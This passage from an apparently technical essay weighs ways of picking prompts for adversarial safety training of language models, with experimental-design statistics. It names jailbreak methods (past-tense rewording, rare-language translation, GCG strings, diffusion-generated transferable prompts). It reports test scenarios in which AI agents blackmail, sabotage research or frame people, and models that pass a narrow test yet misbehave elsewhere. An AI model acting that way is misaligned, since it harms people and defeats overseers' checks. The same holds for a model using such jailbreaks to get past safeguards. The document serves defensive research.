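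In the *SAVeR²* experiments, training converged on the filtered prompts but not on randomly chosen ones. This is some evidence for filtering, but the filter applied to the reasoning problems as well as the harmful prompts, so we can't tell which of the two mattered. We also can't separate the effect of dropping easy prompts from that of drawing fewer hard ones.

The filter also depends on noisy measurements. Sun and colleagues report a group size of four. If the reward were pass or fail, a prompt that fails 2% of the time would show no failures in 92% of groups, making it look the same as a prompt that never fails. Their reward has several parts, including one for giving useful advice along with a refusal, so tied scores should be less common than in the table.

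### What the filters leave out

A filter for moderate difficulty discards some important prompts, including ones on which the model rarely fails and ones on which it always fails. If users send a prompt 10,000 times and the model fails 2% of the time, it gives 200 unsafe answers. If users send another prompt only 100 times and the model fails half the time, it gives 50. If the first prompt asks for help with a biological weapon, even one failure in 10,000 would be too many. Dropping the prompts on which the model always fails leaves its worst weaknesses uncorrected.

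Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations is a good way to fix consistent failures, because the model doesn't have to produce a safe answer by chance. Once the model sometimes refuses, reinforcement learning can reward those refusals. Before reinforcement learning, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 100 harmful prompts, with answers in which a stronger model assessed the request, explained what was wrong with it and refused. Supervised fine-tuning alone raised the share of WildJailbreak requests that their smallest model resisted from 56% to 87%. But it raised the 14-billion-parameter model's share only from 56% to 59%, so a few demonstrations won't always be enough.

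Developers can find rare failures by sampling more answers. They need about 150 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure on a prompt where the model fails 2% of the time. This is practical for a few hundred dangerous prompts. If the model fails once in 10,000 answers, they need about 30,000 answers per prompt for the same chance, which is impractical for most purposes.

Developers may be able to make a model safer on a dangerous request with less effort by relying on spillover, where training on some prompts changes behavior on others. An attacker model can look for variations of the request on which the target model fails more often, and developers can train on those. Experiments are needed to test whether this also makes the model safer on the original prompt, since what a model learns can depend on wording and format.

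Filtering prompts by difficulty is reasonable for a single stage of training, but not for deciding which weaknesses deserve attention at all. The effect of training on a prompt also depends on the training method, so a prompt that gives no signal with groups of eight sampled responses may have a large effect with larger groups or demonstrations.

### Favoring prompts that occur naturally

The remaining factor in $G(x)$ is how often people use each prompt. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) argues that adversarial training has neglected this factor. Models that resist elaborate attack strings often answer the same harmful request if someone puts it in the past tense or translates it into a less common language. These are ordinary sentences that are missing from the training set.

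They start from the distribution $q$ of prompts and answers in natural language and keep only the pairs with a harmful answer. In the result, the probability of a prompt is:

$$\tilde q(x)=\frac{q(x)\,q(\text{harmful}\mid x)}{q(\text{harmful})}$$

A prompt ranks high if it is common and harmful text often follows it. Hu and colleagues call such prompts data-specific and expect them to work on many models, because most models learn from much of the same text. They contrast these prompts with model-specific ones, such as most of GCG's odd strings, which break one model and seldom transfer to others. They argue that developers with a limited budget should train on the prompts most "naturally compatible" with harmful answers.

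Hu and colleagues favor prompts like A, which break most models. This is nearly the opposite of the relative rule, which favors prompts like B.

A diffusion language model generates the data-specific prompts. Ordinary language models write text from left to right, but a diffusion model can fill in any missing part, so it can start from a harmful answer and write prompts that might have led to it. Prompts written this way for one Llama model jailbroke five other models more often than prompts from GCG or from a method that tries many random changes to a prompt.

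They also prove that if the diffusion model's prompts are distributed much like natural ones, the average loss in training will be close to the average loss on natural language. In their experiments, however, they generate 1,000 prompts for each harmful behavior, test them on the current model and keep the 16 that draw the most harmful answers. The pool is modeled on natural language, but the absolute rule then picks from it, so the selected prompts no longer follow the natural distribution.

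Models trained this way were considerably more robust than models trained on fixed datasets. This supports the method as a whole, but the generated prompts were also more varied, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from natural frequency.

The formula for $\tilde q(x)$ multiplies how common a prompt is by how often harm follows, so it measures risk. It has no term for how much it would help to train on that prompt. The model's response to a common past-tense request may be easy or very hard to fix, and we can't tell which from the request's frequency.

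Frequency is also a poor guide when attackers can choose their prompts. A string of odd characters almost never occurs in natural text, but if it gets past a popular model's safety training and someone posts it online, thousands of people may use it the next day. Past frequency is a sensible weight for requests from ordinary users, who don't adapt to the model's weaknesses. For attacks, developers have to estimate how often people would use a prompt once they knew it worked. Hu and colleagues partly allow for this by adding a worst-case step to training, which shifts the numbers that represent each prompt inside the model in whatever direction makes a harmful answer most likely.

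## Testing what each target taught

Failure rates, gaps with a reference model and estimates from a pilot are all predictions about what training will do. To find out which prediction is best, developers have to train copies of one model, each on prompts chosen using one of these measures, and see which copies are safer afterwards.

### The experiment

Start with one model and one pool of candidate prompts. Before scoring anything, take a few whole types of attack out of the pool (every request in Base64, say, or every role-play) and keep them for testing. Then train several copies of the model in each of these groups, which experimenters call arms:

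| Arm | Prompts in training |
|---|---|
| Random | A random sample of the pool |
| Absolute | Those on which the starting model fails most often |
| Relative | Those with the largest gap between the starting model and a reference model |
| Predicted effect | Those with the largest expected benefit, estimated from a pilot |
| Control | Ordinary harmless prompts only |

The first four arms should differ only in their choice of prompts, with the same training method, the same harmless prompts mixed in, and safe answers from the same source. To keep the answers consistent, Gupta and colleagues picked one safe answer to each prompt and reused it in every arm that included the prompt.

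The arms use different amounts of computation even when they train on the same number of prompts. Sampling 64 answers to each of 5,000 prompts takes 320,000 answers for the absolute rule and twice as many for the relative rule, while the random arm needs none. Training all arms on the same number of prompts shows which prompts improve the model more. To learn which rule is worth using, developers should also run a random arm that uses the saved computation to train on extra prompts.

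The absolute and relative arms will share many prompts, because a prompt that often breaks the current model and never breaks the reference ranks high under both rules. If they share 60% of their prompts, any difference between the arms must come from the other 40%. Developers can get a sharper contrast by adding two arms, each trained only on the prompts that one rule selects and the other doesn't.

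The choice of test can decide which arm wins, because a fixed test favors the arm whose training prompts were picked in the same way. A test made of the starting model's failures favors the absolute arm, and one made of gaps with the reference favors the relative arm. Each trained model should therefore face new attacks made specifically against it, by attackers that start from the same point and get the same number of attempts. The attack types left out of the pool show whether the training carries over to unfamiliar attacks, as the held-out tests of GPT-5.6 did. Harmless prompts, including some that look like jailbreaks, test for over-refusal.

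A fixed test that nobody built from any model's failures also helps. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) describes one for a reasoning task in which a model must decide whether one statement follows from another. Eight researchers wrote 1,000 examples they expected to be difficult, without trying them on a model, and the team then removed 21 that too few crowd workers answered correctly. A safety team could have experts write harmful requests and harmless look-alikes in the same way.

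### Subtracting the change that would have happened anyway

Suppose the absolute arm's prompts failed 50% of the time when developers chose them, and fail 12% of the time after training. The drop of 38 points exaggerates the effect, because part of it is regression to the mean. To measure that part, developers can choose twice as many prompts as they need, train on a random half, and leave the other half out. Suppose the prompts left out fall from 50% to 30% on a model that had no safety training in between. The effect of training is then the difference between the two drops:

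$$(50-12)-(50-30)=38-20=18$$

Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*. It assumes parallel trends, meaning that both sets of prompts would have changed by the same amount without the training. Splitting the chosen prompts at random makes this true, apart from chance, but a control group picked another way can break the assumption. For example, random prompts from a pool with an average failure rate of 10% would still fail about 10% of the time on a retest, so using them as controls would give the full 38 points.

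Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, applied difference-in-differences to language model training. They define memorization as the effect that training on a text has on a model's ability to predict that text. They studied the Pythia models, which trained on their data in batches and have saved checkpoints that can be used to measure how each model predicted any text before and after a given batch. For each batch, they took the change in the model's predictions and subtracted the change over the same period on texts the model never trained on. This requires no second training run.

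The same shortcut would mislead developers in safety training. Because of spillover, the prompts left out will improve too. If they fall to 20% on the trained model, comparing the two halves on that model alone gives an effect of only 8 points. The 30% therefore has to come from a model in the control arm:

| Prompts chosen by the absolute rule | Model tested | When chosen (%) | After training (%) |
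|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of training | Control | 50 | 30 |
| Left out of training | Absolute arm | 50 | 20 |
| Included in training | Absolute arm | 50 | 12 |

The 10-point difference between the first two rows is spillover. The last 8 points are specific to the training prompts, much like memorization in the study by Lesci and colleagues. If two rules both produce a total of 18 points, the one with more spillover is more useful.

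Lesci and colleagues found that larger models memorize more of their training data and retain it longer. If safety training follows the same pattern, a test on the training prompts will exaggerate the benefit more for a large model than for a small one.

### When the arms start at different levels

A simpler plan would be to measure how much each arm improved on its own training prompts. But the absolute arm's prompts start with higher failure rates than the relative arm's, and two standard ways of allowing for that can give opposite answers. Write $A_0$ and $A_1$ for the absolute arm's failure rate before and after training, and $R_0$ and $R_1$ for the relative arm's. One method compares the changes:

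$$(A_1-A_0)-(R_1-R_0)=(A_1-R_1)-(A_0-R_0)$$

The other compares the final rates after adjusting for the starting ones:

$$(A_1-R_1)-b\,(A_0-R_0)$$

Within an arm, a prompt's final rate tends to be $b$ points higher for each extra point in its starting rate. The methods agree if $b$ is 1 or if the arms start at the same level.

The disagreement is known as Lord's paradox, after Frederic Lord, who described it in 1967 with an invented example about students' weight. Neither the men nor the women changed in average weight over a year, so comparing the changes showed no difference between them. But men tended to finish the year heavier than women who had started at the same weight, so the adjusted comparison showed that men had gained more.

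Here is a case where adjusting is right. Suppose training has no effect at all. The absolute arm's prompts failed five times in ten when developers chose them, and the relative arm's failed three times in ten. In the invented pool with an average failure rate of 10%, their true rates average 30% and 20%. On a retest the first set falls by 20 points and the second by 10, so comparing changes favors the absolute arm by 10 points, although neither arm learned anything. In that pool $b$ is 0.5, so the adjusted difference is $(30-20)-0.5\times(50-30)=0$, which is correct. (With real prompts from the relative rule, the adjustment would also need the reference model's failure rate. A prompt that rarely breaks the reference is probably easier than average for the current model too.)

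Suppose instead that the absolute arm's prompts all come from a strong family of jailbreaks with a true average of 50%, the relative arm's all come from a weaker family with a true average of 30%, and training again does nothing. Single prompts regress towards their own family's average, so the two averages stay the same, and comparing changes correctly shows no difference. Adjusting with $b=0.5$ gives $(50-30)-0.5\times(50-30)=10$, so the absolute arm appears to have done 10 points worse.

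We cannot tell from the four averages which formula is right, because that depends on what would have happened without training. Testing every arm on the same prompts avoids this problem because all the copies start from the same model, so $A_0$ equals $R_0$ and both formulas reduce to the difference in final rates. Anyone comparing safety methods across models with different starting points still has to choose a formula and defend the assumption behind it.

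### How many models each arm needs

Two models trained by the same rule will not end up equally safe, because chance affects training. Chang and colleagues measured this effect with their 150 small models, six for each of 25 pretraining datasets. A single model's average failure rate, used as an estimate of the average for its dataset, had a standard error of 3.44 percentage points. The true averages for the datasets varied by about as much, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points.

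As a result, one model from each set was often not enough to tell which of two sets led to safer models. In 23.4% of such comparisons, the order was the reverse of that of the averages over all six models. Testing each model on more prompts would not have helped much, because the models really did differ. With this much spread, an experiment with one model per arm and a true difference of 5 points between two arms would make the worse arm look better about 15% of the time.

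The usual formula for the number of models in each arm is:

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between models in the same arm and $\Delta$ is the difference to detect. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With $\sigma=3.44$ and $\Delta=5$, $n$ is 7.4, so each arm needs about eight models.

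If every arm starts from the same pretrained model, fewer are enough. Chang and colleagues estimated that the pretraining run accounted for 32% of the variance between all their models and the order of the examples in post-training for 19%, with the data accounting for the rest. Removing the pretraining part lowers $\sigma$ to about 2.1 points:

| Difference to detect | Models per arm, each from its own pretraining run | Models per arm, all from one pretrained model |
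|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 8 | 3 |
| 3 points | 21 | 8 |
| 2 points | 47 | 18 |

These numbers are rough. The 95% interval for the 19% is 11% to 37%, and the formula gives slightly low numbers for small groups (an exact calculation gives 9 instead of the 8 in the top row, and 4 instead of the 3). The models also failed far more often than a well-trained chat model would. Safer models should vary by fewer points, but the differences between arms would shrink too.

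Starting from one pretrained model also limits how far the conclusion generalizes. Which jailbreaks break a model depends heavily on its pretraining run, so the relative rule could do better on one run and worse on another. A good compromise is to take several pretrained models, put copies of each through every arm, and compare the arms separately for each pretrained model. Any general weakness of a pretrained model then affects all its copies and cancels out. The comparisons also show whether the better rule changes from one pretrained model to another.

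### Chosen failures against random prompts

The most careful test of whether a model learns more from its own failures predates chatbots and used question answering. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) paid crowd workers to write questions about short Wikipedia passages. They randomly assigned each worker to try to fool BERT, try to fool ELECTRA, or write questions with no model involved. BERT and ELECTRA were language models that found answers in a passage. Workers earned 75 cents for five questions, plus 15 cents for each question that fooled the model.

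They then built training sets of equal size. For every passage where at least one question had fooled BERT, one set got the questions that fooled it. A second set got the same number of questions, picked at random from all those written to fool BERT, successful or not. A third got the same number of ordinary questions. Kaushik and colleagues trained several models ten times on each set. These are BERT's average scores (the percentage of answers that were exactly right) on three outside datasets and on a test that other researchers had built by fooling a model called RoBERTa:

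| Test | Questions that fooled BERT | Random questions written to fool BERT | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 42.6 | 51.9 | 56.4 |
| HotpotQA | 27.2 | 37.5 | 41.2 |
| BioASQ | 23.5 | 30.3 | 35.1 |
| Built to fool RoBERTa | 11.0 | 12.4 | 9.1 |

The first two columns come closest to testing the absolute rule. Both sets came from workers with the same incentives, and the set made only of BERT's failures taught BERT less on every test shown. Ye and colleagues similarly found with eva that favoring the prompts with the lowest average reward did slightly worse than choosing prompts at random.

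Part of the reason may be that BERT seems to have been good at questions about dates and people, so workers trying to fool it wrote fewer of those and more that needed arithmetic. Wrong answer keys may also have contributed. Other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions, and if a question's answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly will seem to have been fooled. Such questions would collect in the first set, just as the judge's mistakes collect among the prompts with the highest failure rates.

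In safety training, Gupta and colleagues got a more favorable result. They compared the hardest half of their usable jailbreaks with a random half of the same pool, mixing in an equal number of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. These are the results on WildJailbreak's test prompts:

| Model | Prompts in training | Attack success (%) | Harmless look-alikes refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
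| Llama, 8 billion parameters | Hardest half | 5.1 | 49.0 |
| | Random half | 7.9 | 30.0 |
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | Hardest half | 3.4 | 66.2 |
| | Random half | 6.8 | 52.4 |

Training on the hardest half of the prompts stopped more attacks on both models, but it also made both refuse many more harmless prompts. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the choice of training prompts changes how a model trades off blocking attacks against answering harmless prompts. To show that the hardest prompts are better, someone would have to add harmless prompts to that arm's training data until the models in both arms refused harmless prompts equally often, then compare attack success again.

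These gaps may understate the effect of choosing hard prompts, because a random half of the pool contains about half of the hardest prompts. But the gaps could also be partly chance, since Gupta and colleagues list a single seed and the rates varied within their control run for the smaller model. In that run, the attack success rate was 11.8% partway through training on harmless prompts and 15.7% after twice as many, a change of 3.9 points, which is larger than either gap between the hardest and random halves. Training order may also matter, since the models in the first arm saw the hardest prompts first and the others saw theirs in random order.

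Without harmless prompts in the mix, the two halves hardly differed. Attack success was 2.1% and 3.1% on the larger model, and 1.1% and 0.9% on the smaller one. A test in which nearly every attack fails can't show which rule is better, which is another reason to make new attacks on each trained model.

Zeng, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*, found that choosing difficult examples can weaken safety when the training is not specifically about safety. Their pool had about 300,000 instruction-answer pairs covering mathematics, code, general advice and safety. They trained copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a tenth of the pool, with three seeds for each selection rule. Models trained on the examples with the highest loss under the current model scored 70.8 on ordinary tasks, against 67.9 for models trained on random examples. But they refused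 fewer harmful requests (76.9% against 81.2%) and more harmless ones (11.3% against 9.6%).

The high-loss examples contained 25% more refusals than the pool did, yet the model trained on them was less likely to refuse when it should have. Counting the refusals in a training set is therefore a poor way to predict what the model will learn.

Three seeds are few for judging whether a behavior changed. Zeng and colleagues count a behavior as changed if a bootstrap interval, made by resampling the three results, excludes zero. With three results, the usual version of that interval excludes zero whenever all three differences have the same sign, which happens a quarter of the time by chance. High loss also corresponds only roughly to a high failure rate, because loss depends on how the example answer is worded.

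### Tests unlike the training

Kaushik and colleagues found that the better training set depended on the test. After training on questions that had fooled BERT, RoBERTa got 21.9% of the answers right on the test built to fool RoBERTa, compared with 12.8% after training on ordinary questions. Training on ordinary questions gave better results on most of the outside datasets. Anyone who had used only adversarial tests would have concluded that adversarial data made models more robust in general.

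Anthropic had the same problem with a safety test. In the test's fictional scenarios, an AI agent can achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried several ways of training this out of the model:

| Training data | Size (millions of tokens) | Misaligned actions in the test (%) |
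|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22 |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | 30 | 15 |
| Similar scenarios in which it also reasons about its values | 30 | About 3 |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 | About 1 |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 | About 1 |

A token is a word or part of one. The models in the last two rows did equally well on this test, but they differed in a separate automated audit for many other kinds of misbehavior. Training on scenarios like the test did not improve the audit results, while the model trained on the small advice set did best. In the advice set, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only discusses it, so the model could not have passed the test by recognizing familiar scenarios.

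Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed the same pattern. Anthropic had trained it on scenarios like the test, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations very different from those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

Kutasov and colleagues didn't select scenarios by failure rate, so their work doesn't test the absolute rule. But a developer who finds a failure, writes many prompts like it and trains on those is doing something similar, and would see the same reassuring score on the original test. The relative rule doesn't prevent this either if all its prompts come from one narrow type of attack. Kutasov and colleagues still think it is sensible to train directly on a narrow problem, such as one particular jailbreak, but they object to doing so when the test is meant to represent a much broader failure.

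The quality of the answers had a surprisingly large effect. With scenarios of the same kind, adding reasoning about values to the answers lowered the rate from 15% to about 3%. The advice set depended on its answers even more. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's published principles, the rate rose from about 1% to 19%, but it rose only to 2% when they skipped the step that improved the prompts. A comparison of selection rules therefore has to hold the answers fixed, because an arm with slightly better answers could beat one with better prompts.

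### Absolute against relative

None of these studies includes an arm that subtracts a reference model's failures. Wang and colleagues' experiment on the baseline weight α does compare the two targets directly, but it is too small to show which is better. They would have needed about 370 test prompts, instead of 60, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference as large as the one they measured between the absolute score and their best setting. That estimate allows only for chance in the test, not for variation between training runs.

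Wang and colleagues also note that their method is sensitive to other settings, including β for the attacker and the current model. Changing α changes the size of the attack scores and which rewrites the attacker learns from, so the best values of β may differ with α. A fair comparison would tune them separately for each α, on prompts that are not in the final test.

A much better experiment would be feasible on small models. Researchers could take eight existing pretrained models with 1 billion parameters and train a copy of each in each of the five arms, for a total of 40 training runs. Chang and colleagues needed about 30 hours on one H200 chip for each post-training run, so 40 runs would take about 1,200 hours, less than pretraining two such models from scratch. Scoring the prompts and attacking the trained models would add to this. Eight models would be enough to detect a difference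 of 3 points between any two arms if a rule's advantage is about the same on every pretrained model.
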